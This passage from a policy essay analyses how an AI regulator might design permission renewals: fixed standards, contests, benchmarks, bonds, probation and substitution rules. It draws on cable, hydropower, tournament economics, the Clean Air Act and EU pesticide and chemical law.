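- Is its proposal reasonable for meeting the community's future cable needs, given the cost?

The city can refuse renewal only if it finds against the operator on at least one of these. If the problem is past conduct, the city must have given the operator notice and a chance to fix it. The operator can challenge a refusal in court. The FCC's *Competition, Rate Deregulation and the Commission's Policies* (1990) quotes the statute's aim of protecting operators against unfair denial of renewal.

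An AI regulator could borrow these four questions with few changes. They cover the licensee's plans and its ability to carry them out as well as its past, unlike the FCC's renewal test since 1996. A would have to present its plans for its next models, and the regulator could compare A's previous plans with what A then did. C's offer would be irrelevant, but B's results might be evidence that a lower failure rate was achievable at reasonable cost.

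The timetable for franchise renewal would need changing for AI permissions. According to FindLaw (2024), a city may open the proceedings in a six-month period that begins 36 months before the franchise expires. For a two-year AI permission, that period would begin a year before the permission took effect.

Hydropower applicants do compete for a new licence. Under section 15 of the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gives it to the applicant whose final proposal is "best adapted to serve the public interest". The Commission compares the applicants' need for the electricity and how safely, reliably and cost-effectively they plan to supply it, among other things. It must also consider the existing licensee's record of compliance. Since 1986 the Act has barred the Commission from deciding the outcome or transferring the project because of insignificant differences between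 the proposals.

A dam's licensee keeps its project in a near-tie because changing the operator is costly and a small advantage in a rival's proposal may not be real. This protects the licensee less than a strong renewal expectancy would, which the FCC gave broadcasters because they had served well. A rival that takes over a dam must also compensate the old licensee for its net investment, which addresses one of Williamson's worries about transferring equipment.

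The word "insignificant" is the weak point, because a regulator with no number in mind can apply it to almost any difference. An AI regulator should fix the margin in advance, such as 0.3 failures per 1,000 runs. It should then apply the margin to the rate it expects from C rather than the rate C promises, because a promised rate will almost always look significantly better than a real one.

### Promises by AI developers

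AI developers have already made public promises that outsiders can check. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights and report on models' abilities and limits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

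These scores are a poor guide to how many promises the companies broke, because a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. The study does show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a promise had been kept. For a regulator, such a promise is nearly as bad as a broken one, because a promise that nobody can check shouldn't count for much in a contest.

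At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August.

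A promise to publish a document is about the easiest to keep and to check, but the frameworks' contents were weaker. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. As with the vague offers in Oakland, a developer can keep every word of a loosely written framework without doing much to reduce risk.

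Companies can also rewrite their voluntary policies when circumstances change, sometimes for good reasons. In 2026, Anthropic revised its commitment to pause. A regulator that gave C a permission because of a policy on C's website would have nothing to enforce if C changed that policy.

The next public test of developers' promises will come within two months, when the September accord's deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards fall. Both are again promises to set up a process. C is asking the regulator to rely on a promise of a specific safety result, such as a failure rate, but there is almost no public record of developers making such promises and then having someone independent measure the result.

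### How much the regulator has to believe

Suppose C's model will turn out in one of two ways. With probability *p* it has the promised rate of 0.5, and otherwise it has a rate of 2.5. Its expected rate is

0.5*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 − 2*p*.

C's expected rate is below A's 1.6 only if *p* exceeds 0.45, and below B's 0.9 only if *p* exceeds 0.80. A newcomer therefore needs much more credibility to displace a good licensee than a mediocre one, even if the regulator gives neither any extra weight for its record. With the 0.3 margin for insignificant differences, C would need an expected rate below 1.3 to displace A, so *p* must exceed 0.60.

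At *p* = 0.5, C's expected rate is 1.5, slightly better than A's. This average can mislead, because there is an even chance that C's rate is really 2.5, above the limit of 2.0. If it is, the regulator has replaced a developer that met the standard with one that doesn't. A regulator that would accept at most a 10% chance of this would need *p* to be at least 0.9.

C can also make its case look better by promising more. If it promised 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the regulator left *p* unchanged, C would need a *p* of only 0.375 to beat A. The regulator should instead lower *p* as C's promise gets bolder. The FCC was slow to learn this from applicants' promises of local programmes.

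A's future rate is also uncertain. Its rate of 1.6 describes its current models, and it will release several more during the next term. If there is a 20% chance that A's rate rises to 2.5, its expected rate is 1.78, and C needs a *p* of only 0.36. The regulator should therefore treat both the record and the promise as evidence about what a developer's models will do over the next two years, although the record is better evidence.

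The hard part is estimating *p*. If C has made forecasts for its earlier models, the regulator can compare them with the actual results. That would tell it more than the average score from the White House study, about 0.53, which measures disclosure across eight quite different commitments. It would be a mistake to use that score as *p* and conclude that C beats A but not B. The regulator should also ask how C intends to reach 0.5 and whether any developer has reached that rate using similar methods.

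The regulator can often avoid most of the guessing by waiting until C has a finished model and testing it before anyone uses it. A broadcasting regulator can't do the same with a television station's next three years of programmes. If C must submit a finished model with its application, C's rate at the start of the term is a measurement, like A's. C's promises then matter only for its later models and its conduct, such as how fast it reports incidents.

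### Bonds, penalties and probation

For those later models, the regulator can require C to deposit a bond, a sum of money that C loses if its measured rate turns out to be 2.5. Suppose the permission is worth $1 billion to C whether or not C keeps its promise. If C knows its own *p*, it expects to lose (1 − *p*) times the bond, so applying is worthwhile only if that loss is less than $1 billion. The bond has to be about $1.8 billion to deter developers whose *p* is below 0.45, and $5 billion to deter those whose *p* is below 0.80.

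These sums are very large because a developer with a poor chance of success will still gamble when the prize is large. The regulator could use a smaller bond if it also withdrew the permission after a failure. If C then kept only a quarter of the permission's value, a bond of about $1.1 billion would deter developers whose chance of success was below 0.45. Even a bond of that size would shut out a small company with good prospects and little cash. It also wouldn't deter a developer that believed its own forecast, and overconfidence may well be more common among AI developers than fraud.

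A penalty that grows with the shortfall is easier on newcomers. The regulator might charge $50 million for every 0.1 by which the measured rate exceeds the promised one. If C promised 0.5 and achieved 0.9, it would pay $200 million, and at 2.5 it would pay $1 billion. C would then have a reason to promise what it expects to achieve. The regulator should take the measurements itself, because the charge gives developers a strong reason to make their test results look good.

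Whatever the amount, the regulator should hold the money from the start and have a fixed rule for when to keep it, because Oakland had a right to damages and still never managed to discipline its cable company. The regulator should also write the winner's promises into the permission. Britain did this in 1991, when the ITC had to include conditions in each ITV licence requiring the company to deliver the service it had proposed. C's limit would then be 0.5 or close to it, while A's would still be 2.0. C would have little ground to object, since it won by promising 0.5.

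Probation is probably the best of these tools for AI, because two developers can serve the public at the same time. Suppose the regulator thinks *p* is only 0.3. Replacing A with C immediately would give an expected rate of 1.9, worse than keeping A. Instead, it could let C serve 5% of A's users for six months while A kept the rest. The expected rate across all those users would rise very slightly, from 1.60 to about 1.62. If C's rate proved to be 0.5, C would take over, and if it proved to be 2.5, A would stay. The expected rate after probation would be

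0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.27.

So a rival the regulator mostly disbelieves can still be worth trying. If the law capped the number of permissions, it would have to allow an extra developer during the trial. The calculation also assumes that six months is long enough to tell a rate of 0.5 from one of 2.5, and that C doesn't take special care during probation and relax afterwards. The regulator could partly address these problems by holding C's bond for the rest of the term and testing each new model C released.

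## How fixed, contest and benchmark rules change effort on safety

A bond gives C a reason to keep its promise, but the renewal rule affects how hard every developer works on safety. In simple economic models, a company works hardest when it is close to the threshold for keeping its permission. That threshold differs under fixed standards, contests and benchmarks.

### Effort under a fixed standard

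Suppose a developer's measured safety score is

*s* + *e* + noise,

where *s* is the score its model would get without extra work, *e* is the effort the developer adds, and the noise is luck in testing. (A higher score is safer here, unlike with failure rates.) The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Effort costs *e*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last, and keeping the permission is worth 100.

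The developer keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. The cost of one more unit is *e*, and the gain is 100 times the increase in the chance of passing. If *d* is the distance from the starting score up to the pass mark, this gives

*e* = 3.99 × exp(−(*d* − *e*)²/200),

where exp(*x*) is 2.718 to the power *x*, and 3.99 is 100 times the height of the normal curve at its peak.

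| Starting score | Effort | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 above the pass mark | 0.5 | 98% |
| 10 above | 2.0 | 88% |
| 4 below | 4.0 | 50% |
| 10 below | 3.2 | 25% |
| 20 below | 0.6 | 3% |

A developer that starts 20 points above or below the pass mark puts almost no further effort into safety, because more effort would very probably not change the result. Effort is highest when the developer is about equally likely to pass or fail, but that uncertainty is a problem for a regulator that also wants users to be able to rely on the service.

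The table shows only the effort that the renewal rule adds. Developers also work on safety because they fear lawsuits, want to keep customers or care about the harm their models could do. The table still explains why moving the pass mark has mixed effects. If the mark rises, developers who were passing easily work harder, but weak ones may stop trying. Granting longer permissions for better scores helps because it gives developers who pass easily a second, higher mark to aim for.

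### Effort in a contest

The standard model of a contest comes from the economics of pay. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though nobody's skills grow that quickly. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that makes people in more junior jobs work harder.

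In their model, two equally able workers choose how much effort to make, luck adds to or subtracts from each one's output, and whoever has the higher output gets the larger prize. The margin of victory doesn't matter. Each worker adds effort until

marginal cost of effort = (*W*<sub>1</sub> − *W*<sub>2</sub>) × *g*(0),

where *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the winner's and loser's prizes. The term *g*(0) measures how much one more unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning when the two are level. If each worker's luck is normal with standard deviation σ, then *g*(0) = 1/(2σ√π).

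Now let two developers compete for one permission. With a prize gap of 100, a σ of 10 and the same cost of effort as before, each chooses

*e* = 100 ÷ (2 × 10 × 1.772) ≈ 2.8.

If σ doubles to 20, effort halves to 1.4, because more of the result depends on luck. The regulator's inconsistency counts as luck here, so applicants in a case like Pasadena, where the FCC's officials couldn't agree on a winner, had little reason to spend money on being slightly better. The model therefore gives another reason to doubt that broadcasting contests improved programmes much.

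With the same prize, the most effort a fixed standard produced was 4.0. A contest produces less because the outcome depends on the rival's luck as well as the developer's own. If five equal developers compete for one permission, each one's effort falls to about 2.3, and with ten it falls to about 1.5, because most of them are unlikely to win whatever they do.

Lazear and Rosen show that a contest and a fixed standard can both produce the efficient amount of effort if the employer chooses the prizes well. A regulator has less control over the prize, because the market decides what a permission is worth. Their better argument for contests is that a ranking is unaffected by luck that changes everyone's score equally. If harder test questions lower every developer's score by 15 points, a fixed pass mark could fail developers whose models are as safe as before, but their ranking would stay the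 same. In their model, comparing two developers is less noisy than applying a fixed standard only if this shared luck varies more than each developer's individual luck. That may well be true in the first year of a new test, but a regulator can also reduce the shared luck by trying out the questions before they count.

### How contests go wrong

Real developers don't start level. If one starts *h* points ahead and both have the same costs, each one's effort in this model is

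*e* = 2.82 × exp(−*h*²/400).

When one developer leads by 20 points, both choose a safety effort of about 1.0, because the laggard is discouraged and the leader can relax. Renewal expectancy works like a head start, so giving 10 points to a licensee that is level with its challenger lowers both efforts to 2.2. But if the challenger is 10 points ahead, the same 10 points level the contest and raise both efforts to 2.8.

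A developer that is behind in a contest also has a reason to gamble. If it trails its rival by 20 points and both have a standard deviation of 10, it has about an 8% chance of winning. If it raises its own standard deviation to 30, for example by replacing well-tested filters with a promising but untried method, its chance rises to about 26%. Its average safety hasn't improved, and it is now much more likely to be very unsafe. A contest always gives at least one developer this incentive, because someone is always behind. Under a fixed standard, developers below the pass mark have the same incentive, but those above it have a reason to avoid gambling, and every developer can be above it.

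Contestants might also agree not to try. Two equal developers each have a 50% chance of winning whether both choose 2.8 or both choose zero, and at zero each saves about 4 in costs. Each would be tempted to cheat on the deal, but the same few companies would meet at every renewal and could punish cheating later. (Competition law forbids some such deals, though it can also get in the way of useful cooperation on safety.)

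Finally, a contestant can win by making its rival perform worse. An AI developer might withhold a warning about a flaw in a widely used safeguard, or publish a way to bypass a rival's filters just before the regulator tests them. The survey *Sabotage in contests* (2015) finds that most sabotage is aimed at the most able contestant and that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. In the example file, B would therefore be the main target. Damage to B's safeguards would harm the public more than damage to a competitor's sales figures, because B's users would bear the risk.

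### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested contests mostly on students, who choose numbers to represent effort and pay more for higher numbers. *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) compared contests with piece rates, which pay for each unit of output. It reported ten experiments with 225 students at New York University, according to a summary by Preuß, Schweda and Worch. Average effort in equal contests was close to the prediction and about the same as under piece rates. But individuals' effort varied far more in contests, with a variance more than three times as high in every contest as under piece rates.

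This variation matters more to a safety regulator than to an employer. An employer with a thousand sales staff can tolerate some who hardly try, as long as the average is good. A regulator overseeing five frontier developers has more reason to worry, because a single developer that hardly tries to make its models safe may cause a catastrophe.

Schotter and Weigelt tested unfair contests in 1992, and *Male and Female Effort Levels* (Guennewig, 1994) reports their results. In an equal contest, average effort was 77.9, against a prediction of 73.75. In an unfair one, the disadvantaged player had to beat the other by 25 points to win, and theory predicted that both players' effort would drop to 58.39. Disadvantaged players were discouraged about as much as predicted, averaging 58.65, but favoured players averaged 74.5, only slightly less than in the equal contest. Guennewig replicated the main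 findings with students in Illinois. In the 1987 experiments, by contrast, players whose effort cost more than their opponents' tried harder than theory predicted, so a disadvantage doesn't always discourage players.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, measured sabotage between workers, which companies would normally hide. They put 336 students into groups of four, each with one employer and three workers, for 30 rounds. The employer chose either equal pay or a larger prize for the worker with the highest output. Each worker then chose an amount of effort, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage, which lowered the output of the other two workers.

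| Average per worker | Equal pay | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output | 13.6 | 16.0 |

The contest raised effort by about half and nearly doubled sabotage. Each worker had two saboteurs, so the extra sabotage cancelled 10.6 of the 13.0 extra units of effort. In the statistical analysis, only one of the four prize gaps raised output compared with equal pay, and that result was weak.

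When all four people in a group could exchange messages, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4 and output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. Employers in these groups chose equal pay 60% of the time, up from 29%. But messaging no longer improved effort or reduced sabotage in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Calling the harmful option "sabotage" and describing the game as a workplace also reduced average sabotage, to 7.1.

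These results show that a regulator could see effort rise in a contest and still get little extra safety. They don't show that a fixed standard beats a contest, because workers on equal pay had no standard to meet. Developers also have much more at stake than the students, who earned about €19 each, and much more to lose if someone catches them.

A regulator that must rank developers may do better to penalise the worst than to reward the best. In the experiment reported in *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (2015), combining a reward at the top with a penalty at the bottom produced the most effort, but effort varied least when participants were only trying to avoid last place. Consistent effort is probably more valuable than greater effort where one bad performer can do most of the damage. However, this rule would penalise the last-placed developer even if every developer were safe.

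### Yardstick competition

If a regulator sets a monopoly's price according to that firm's own costs, the firm gains little by cutting them. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes a benchmark instead, with each firm's price based on the costs of identical firms.

Suppose three hospitals spend $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000 on the same operation, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other two. The cheapest hospital receives $10,500 and keeps $1,500. The most expensive receives $9,500 and loses $1,500. No hospital can raise its own payment by spending more, and each keeps everything it saves. In Shleifer's model, this leads every firm to cut costs by the socially efficient amount. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, similarly pays hospitals a set rate for each type of case.

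A safety regulator could require each developer to match the average score of the others. In the earlier model, with equal developers, effort is 2.8 with two developers, 3.6 with five, and close to 4.0 with many, because averaging more rivals' scores cancels out more of the luck in them. But each developer has only a 50% chance of passing. If the regulator lets developers pass with scores up to 10 points below the average, the chance with five developers rises to 81% and effort falls to 2.4.

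The main advantage of a yardstick is that the pass mark keeps up with the industry. If a new technique adds 10 points to everyone's score, the yardstick rises by 10, while a fixed mark becomes easier to meet until the regulator revises it. The yardstick also falls if all developers get worse together. That kind of adjustment is acceptable for hospital prices, which ought to rise when treatment becomes more expensive for everyone, but not for catastrophic risk, so a safety yardstick needs a fixed minimum.

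The firms in Shleifer's model are identical, or differ in ways the regulator can observe and adjust for. AI developers differ in what their models can do and who uses them. A developer with a weak model may have few severe failures because the model isn't capable of much harm, so it would be unreasonable to judge other developers against its record without an adjustment.

If today's results set the next term's pass mark, a developer that improves makes its own next renewal harder. This is usually called the ratchet effect. Suppose the mark is the average failure rate of five developers. A developer that cuts its rate by 0.5 then lowers the mark by 0.1. If the mark is instead the best developer's rate, any cut that developer makes lowers the mark by the full amount. That developer might hold back safety work, or it might press on because a stricter mark could drive out its rivals, depending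 on how many users it would gain.

### The Clean Air Act floor

The United States has used a benchmark for toxic air pollutants since 1990. Before that, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wide discretion to set limits, and it issued standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Congress then listed more than 100 pollutants and told the EPA to start from what the cleanest plants had already achieved.

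The rule sets a floor, meaning the least demanding limit the EPA may choose:

- A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.
- Where an industry category has 30 or more plants, existing plants must match the average of the best-performing 12%.
- Where it has fewer than 30, they must match the average of the best five.

The EPA (2015) finds the floor for existing plants by ranking them on emissions data from questionnaires and other sources, then averaging the emissions of the best performers. It can set a stricter limit, known as a beyond-the-floor standard, if that is achievable given cost and other factors. Congress also provided for further controls later if the remaining emissions posed an unacceptable risk.

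This split between an initial limit and a later risk check is the best thing in the law for an AI regulator to copy. The EPA could act before settling how much risk was tolerable, and a plant owner could hardly call a limit impossible when other plants were already meeting it. The later check covers cases where even the best plants pollute too much.

But the meaning of "best-performing" was open to dispute. In a ruling on brick kilns available from FindLaw, the D.C. Circuit described how the EPA once set minimum standards for hazardous waste burners. The EPA took the best 12% of plants, identified the control technology that the median plant in that group used, and based the limit on the worst-performing plant with the same technology. The resulting limit suited a plant much worse than the best ones, and the court rejected the method in 2001. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if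 it saw that the safest developers use misuse filters and then set the limit at whatever the worst developer with a misuse filter achieves.

Allowing for luck can also weaken a benchmark. A plant may have the lowest emissions in one test by chance, so the EPA adds an allowance for variation. In a proposed rule for boilers, critics found that the allowance was so generous that in most subcategories the limit based on the best boiler was looser than the limit based on the average of the best 12%. The regulator should therefore test the best performers more often rather than guess how much they vary.

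### Why few developers make a weak benchmark

The Clean Air Act's rule for small categories, which sets the benchmark at the average of the best five plants, works badly for frontier AI because there are so few developers. The best five are 17% of an industry with 29 plants and half of an industry with ten. If there are only five developers, the best five include all of them, and a benchmark that should represent the leaders becomes the industry average.

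Suppose five developers have severe failure rates of 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 per 1,000 runs. The limit is their average, 1.6, so the developer in the middle passes without changing anything. If the safest developer cuts its rate from 0.9 to 0.4, the limit tightens only to 1.5. If the least safe developer instead lets its rate rise from 2.4 to 4.4, the limit loosens to 2.0 for everyone, and the developer at 1.9 now passes too.

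The problem is worse in the example file, where A and B average 1.25 and C can't be included because it has achieved nothing yet. Including D's 6.0 raises the average to 2.83, which is looser than the fixed standard of 2.0. Whether A fails or passes easily therefore depends on whether the regulator includes D.

Averaging only the best one or two would fix that problem, but the limit would then depend heavily on one company's test results and on whether it chose to show its best work. Excluding each developer's own result, as Shleifer's rule does, also fails when there are only two developers. B's limit would be A's 1.6 and A's would be B's 0.9, so B, the safer company, would face the looser limit and could let its failures rise by more than three quarters. A regulator with so few developers should use one limit for all of them and treat the benchmark as evidence of what is achievable, rather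 than as a formula that sets the limit.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1999, Japan's Top Runner programme has based energy-efficiency targets on the most efficient model on the market in each product class, such as refrigerators or cars. The government adjusts that model's figure for expected technical progress, and may leave out a product that depends on unusual technology. The result becomes the target for every manufacturer, typically three to ten years later.

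The delay is the important feature because it gives a weak manufacturer time to catch up and a deadline to work towards, instead of an immediate ban.

Japanese government figures show that refrigerators became about 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, compared with an expected 31%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the programme, and beating the target by so much may mean that the target was easy. Some of the measured gain also came from flaws in the test, which Japan revised in 2006 because the official consumption figures were far below what households used. AI tests have the same weakness, and a benchmark rule makes it worse because one developer that games the test can set an unrealistic target for the others.

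Two other features suit AI less well. A manufacturer has to meet the target on average across the products it sells, so it can offset an inefficient refrigerator with an efficient one. A very safe model doesn't offset a dangerous one in the same way, so an AI regulator should apply the limit to each model. The penalties are also mild, consisting mainly of recommendations and publicity before any order or fine. Japan's appliance makers are household names and may care a lot about publicity, but an AI developer may accept it rather than lose months of sales.

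### AI races and a proposed safety auction

AI developers already compete in a contest that the regulator didn't design and that rewards something other than safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's level of care.

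If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

care = μ/(*n* × *h*), up to a maximum of 1,

where μ is how widely capability can vary, *n* is the number of teams, and *h* is hostility. Hostility is 0 if a team would be equally happy for a rival to win safely and 1 if it would find that as bad as a disaster. With μ at 1 and *h* at 0.5, two teams are completely careful. Five teams choose 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

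The numbers mean little, since nobody can measure hostility on this scale. The model also has a single prize for finishing first, whereas several AI companies have sold similar models side by side for years. It still shows that competition can raise or lower effort on safety, depending on what it takes to win. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) studied a race in which companies copy whichever strategy pays best. It found that when someone can win soon, there is a middle range of risk in which everyone would be better off if all were careful, but careless companies do best. Regulation is useful in that range. At higher risks companies choose to be careful anyway, and at lower risks speed is worth the danger.

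A renewal rule therefore has to outweigh the commercial gain from releasing sooner. In the earlier contest, two developers each chose an effort of 2.8. If each unit of safety work also delays release and costs 1 in lost sales, effort falls to 1.8. If the delay costs 3 a unit, neither developer makes any extra effort. Delay also weakens a fixed standard, but less so if the standard applies to everyone, because developers that must all do the same tests lose fewer sales to each other. Only D, which is outside the regulator's reach, gains from the delay.

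*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Marco Bornstein and colleagues, proposes combining a minimum with a contest. A regulator rejects any submitted model that falls below a safety threshold. It then compares each remaining model with another chosen at random and gives the developer of the safer one an extra reward. Bornstein and colleagues call this an all-pay auction because each developer's bid is the money it spends on safety, which it doesn't get back if it loses.

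In one version of the model, a developer for which the reward is fairly small spends

*p* + 3*v*²(1 − *p*)²/(1 − *F*),

where *p* is the cost of just meeting the threshold, *v* is what the reward is worth to that developer, and *F* is the share of potential applicants for which approval and the reward together are worth less than *p*. The paper measures all the sums on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the second part of the formula is positive, every developer that takes part goes beyond the minimum. The paper reports a 20% gain in safety and a 15% gain in participation over a plain minimum standard.

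In the formula, the minimum accounts for most of the spending when the reward is small. If *p* and *F* are both 0.5, spending is 0.5 + 1.5*v*². A reward worth 0.2 adds only 0.06 to the 0.5 that the threshold requires, and a reward worth 0.1 adds 0.015. Small rewards, such as a slightly faster review, would therefore probably achieve very little. The formula also assumes that the regulator can see which AI model is safer, and it leaves out sabotage.

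This is still one of the better ideas for comparing developers with their rivals, because a developer that loses the comparison keeps its permission. If the regulator ranks two safe models in the wrong order, one developer misses out on a bonus, whereas a similar mistake in a broadcasting contest could put a company out of business. If the regulator paid the reward in public money or longer permission terms, it could also end the experiment without taking anyone's product off the market.

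### A under a benchmark at B's level

Suppose the regulator renews A's permission under the fixed standard and announces that the limit for the next term will be B's current rate of 0.9. If A's rate stays at 1.6, it will fail at its next renewal.

A has two years to make the 44% cut. If it releases a new model every four months, it needs an average cut of about 9% per model across six models. That looks feasible, so A is probably in the range where a rule produces a lot of effort. A developer starting at 6.0 would need cuts of about 27% per model and might give up or try a risky, untested method.

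The regulator should keep the limit at 0.9 for the whole term, even if B improves to 0.6, so that A's target doesn't change and B can't make A lose its permission by improving just before the deadline. It should also test B's models repeatedly before relying on B's rate, and check that A's and B's models are capable of similar harm. If B's rate later rises to 1.3, that doesn't by itself justify loosening the limit.

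If A gets down to 1.1, it will have cut its failures by almost a third and still be over the limit. Refusing renewal would take away a product much safer than the one the regulator approved two years earlier. Unless the regulator can say what harm makes 1.1 unacceptable, it would do better to renew for one year and require A to meet the limit by then.

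## Refusing renewal because a safer product exists

A benchmark set at B's level gives A time to catch up. A harsher rule would deny A renewal now, even though it meets the fixed standard, because its users could switch to B. Regulators call this substitution. The European Union has such a rule for pesticides and a related one for industrial chemicals, and Norway applied a version to medicines for half a century.

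### The pesticide procedure

Under *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the EU approves the ingredients that act on the pest (active substances), and each member state authorises the products containing them. Every product must pass a fixed test of its effects on health and the environment.

The EU also labels an approved substance a "candidate for substitution" if it meets at least one of seven criteria, most of them about how hazardous it is. One criterion is that the amount a person can safely eat each day is much lower than for most similar substances. The EU approves candidates for at most seven years, and other substances usually for ten or fifteen. The first list, published in January 2015, named 77 of the 422 substances then approved.

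When a company wants to sell a product containing a candidate, or to renew its authorisation, the member state must compare the product with the alternatives. Article 50 requires it to refuse or restrict the product for a particular crop if the comparison demonstrates all of the following:

- An authorised product or a non-chemical method already exists for the same use and is significantly safer.
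- Switching would cause no significant economic or practical disadvantages.
- Enough different chemicals or methods would remain to keep the pest from becoming resistant.
- The authority has taken account of minor uses, such as crops grown on a small scale, which might lose their only treatment.

The European Commission's *Guidance document on Comparative Assessment and Substitution of Plant Protection Products* (2014) recommends checking the farming conditions first and stopping as soon as one of them rules out substitution. If none does, the authority compares the products on the criterion that made the substance a candidate for substitution, and only then on all their risks. In the Commission's example, the authority keeps the original product because the alternative, though better for people who eat the crop, endangers aquatic life and needs strict precautions of its own.

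For environmental risks, an alternative is "significantly safer" if its ratio of harmful dose to expected exposure is at least ten times the original product's. If the original's ratio is 20, the alternative's must be at least 200. Health risks have no such threshold. The Commission also considers it impracticable to weigh a health risk against an environmental one, because the authority would first have to convert both into a common value, such as money.

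A product that farmers need to try in practice can get one authorisation of up to five years without comparison. Annex IV of the Regulation likewise bars substitution until there has been a chance to gain any practical experience needed. If a member state withdraws a product at renewal, the withdrawal takes effect three years later or when the substance's approval ends, whichever is sooner.

### Why nobody lost an authorisation

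Member states carried out 278 of these assessments in 2015 and 2016 and replaced no products. With a refusal rate of 1%, the chance of no refusals in 278 cases would be about 6%.

The list of candidates did shrink, but for other reasons. According to PAN Europe's *Candidates for Substitution*, a page by a group that campaigns against pesticides, 50 of the substances were left in 2023. The EU had banned some as too toxic and manufacturers had withdrawn others, but no authority had substituted any. The ordinary approval process therefore removed hazardous substances while the comparison removed none. (*The slow decrease of active substance candidates for substitution*, a scholarly article, reports that the number of candidates later began to grow again.)

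National authorities mainly blamed a lack of viable alternatives, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an early estimate for Germany was that alternatives might be available for about 40% of the uses of products containing candidates. Even where an alternative works, farmers may need both products in rotation to prevent resistance, and the other conditions have to hold too. The same estimate implied about 18,500 comparisons between pairs of products, which gives an authority good reason to stop at the first condition that fails.

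Authorities may also accept too readily that a product has no alternative. In a letter from PAN Europe, *Misleading information on the alternatives for candidates for substitution*, Muilerman (2023) called the approach to resistance flawed and asked the Commission to have independent researchers check countries' claims that no alternatives exist. Independent checks would be worth doing because the Commission lets authorities ask manufacturers for the information, although it tells them to check and supplement it. Countries can legitimately reach different answers because, as the Dutch regulator Ctgb points out, the available alternatives depend on national farming practices.

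The EU is now debating how often to review pesticides. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) argues that systematic renewals use significant resources without matching gains in safety. The Commission proposed unlimited approval for some pesticides, but not for candidates for substitution (Dupré and Kpenou, *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation*, 2025). Member states' governments would reserve unlimited approval for low-risk substances and approve most others for 15 years at first and 25 at each renewal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers*. The European Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027 (Boursorama, *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027*, 2026). If the EU reviews a substance only once in 25 years, it will have fewer chances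 to notice that the substance should be a candidate for substitution.

### REACH puts the burden on the company

REACH, the EU's 2006 law on industrial chemicals, puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas a pesticide authority has to show that a good alternative exists. A company that wants to keep using a chemical on the EU's authorisation list must usually show that there is no good alternative and that the benefits to society outweigh the risk. The exception is a company that can show it adequately controls the risk. Applicants submit an analysis of alternatives, which covers whether each one would work, what it would cost and whether it would reduce the overall risk. Authorisations have a review date, and the company must update its analysis to keep its authorisation.

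This is less strict than it looks, because a company that applies in time can keep using the chemical until the Commission decides. A pigment maker applied in November 2013 to keep supplying lead chromates for paints and plastics. The EU's expert committees gave their opinions in December 2014. The law then allowed the Commission three months to draft a decision, but it didn't grant the authorisation until September 2016. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had granted the authorisation while still unsure whether alternatives were available. The Commission lost its appeal in 2021.

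The decision on chromium trioxide, which is used in metal plating, took longer. A group of suppliers applied in 2015 on behalf of many users, and the Commission authorised the main uses in December 2020. The Court of Justice annulled most of that authorisation in April 2023 but left it in force for another year. The suppliers had defined the uses so broadly that an alternative could be suitable for some of the products covered but not others.

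If an AI regulator required a developer to prove that no other model could serve its users, the proof would be difficult because the developer's model has many uses and the developer knows little about the safer alternative. The regulator should at least not let the developer gain from a slow decision. While the decision is pending, a short extension with stricter safeguards would be better than an open-ended right to continue deployment.

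### Norway's need clause

Norway's rule did lead to refusals. From 1928, a manufactured medicine had to be "medically justified" before anyone could sell it there. A 1938 amendment, in force from 1941, added that it must be needed. In practice, it had to treat something that existing medicines didn't, or work better or cost less than they did. Approvals lasted five years, after which the authority reassessed the drug, including whether it was still needed.

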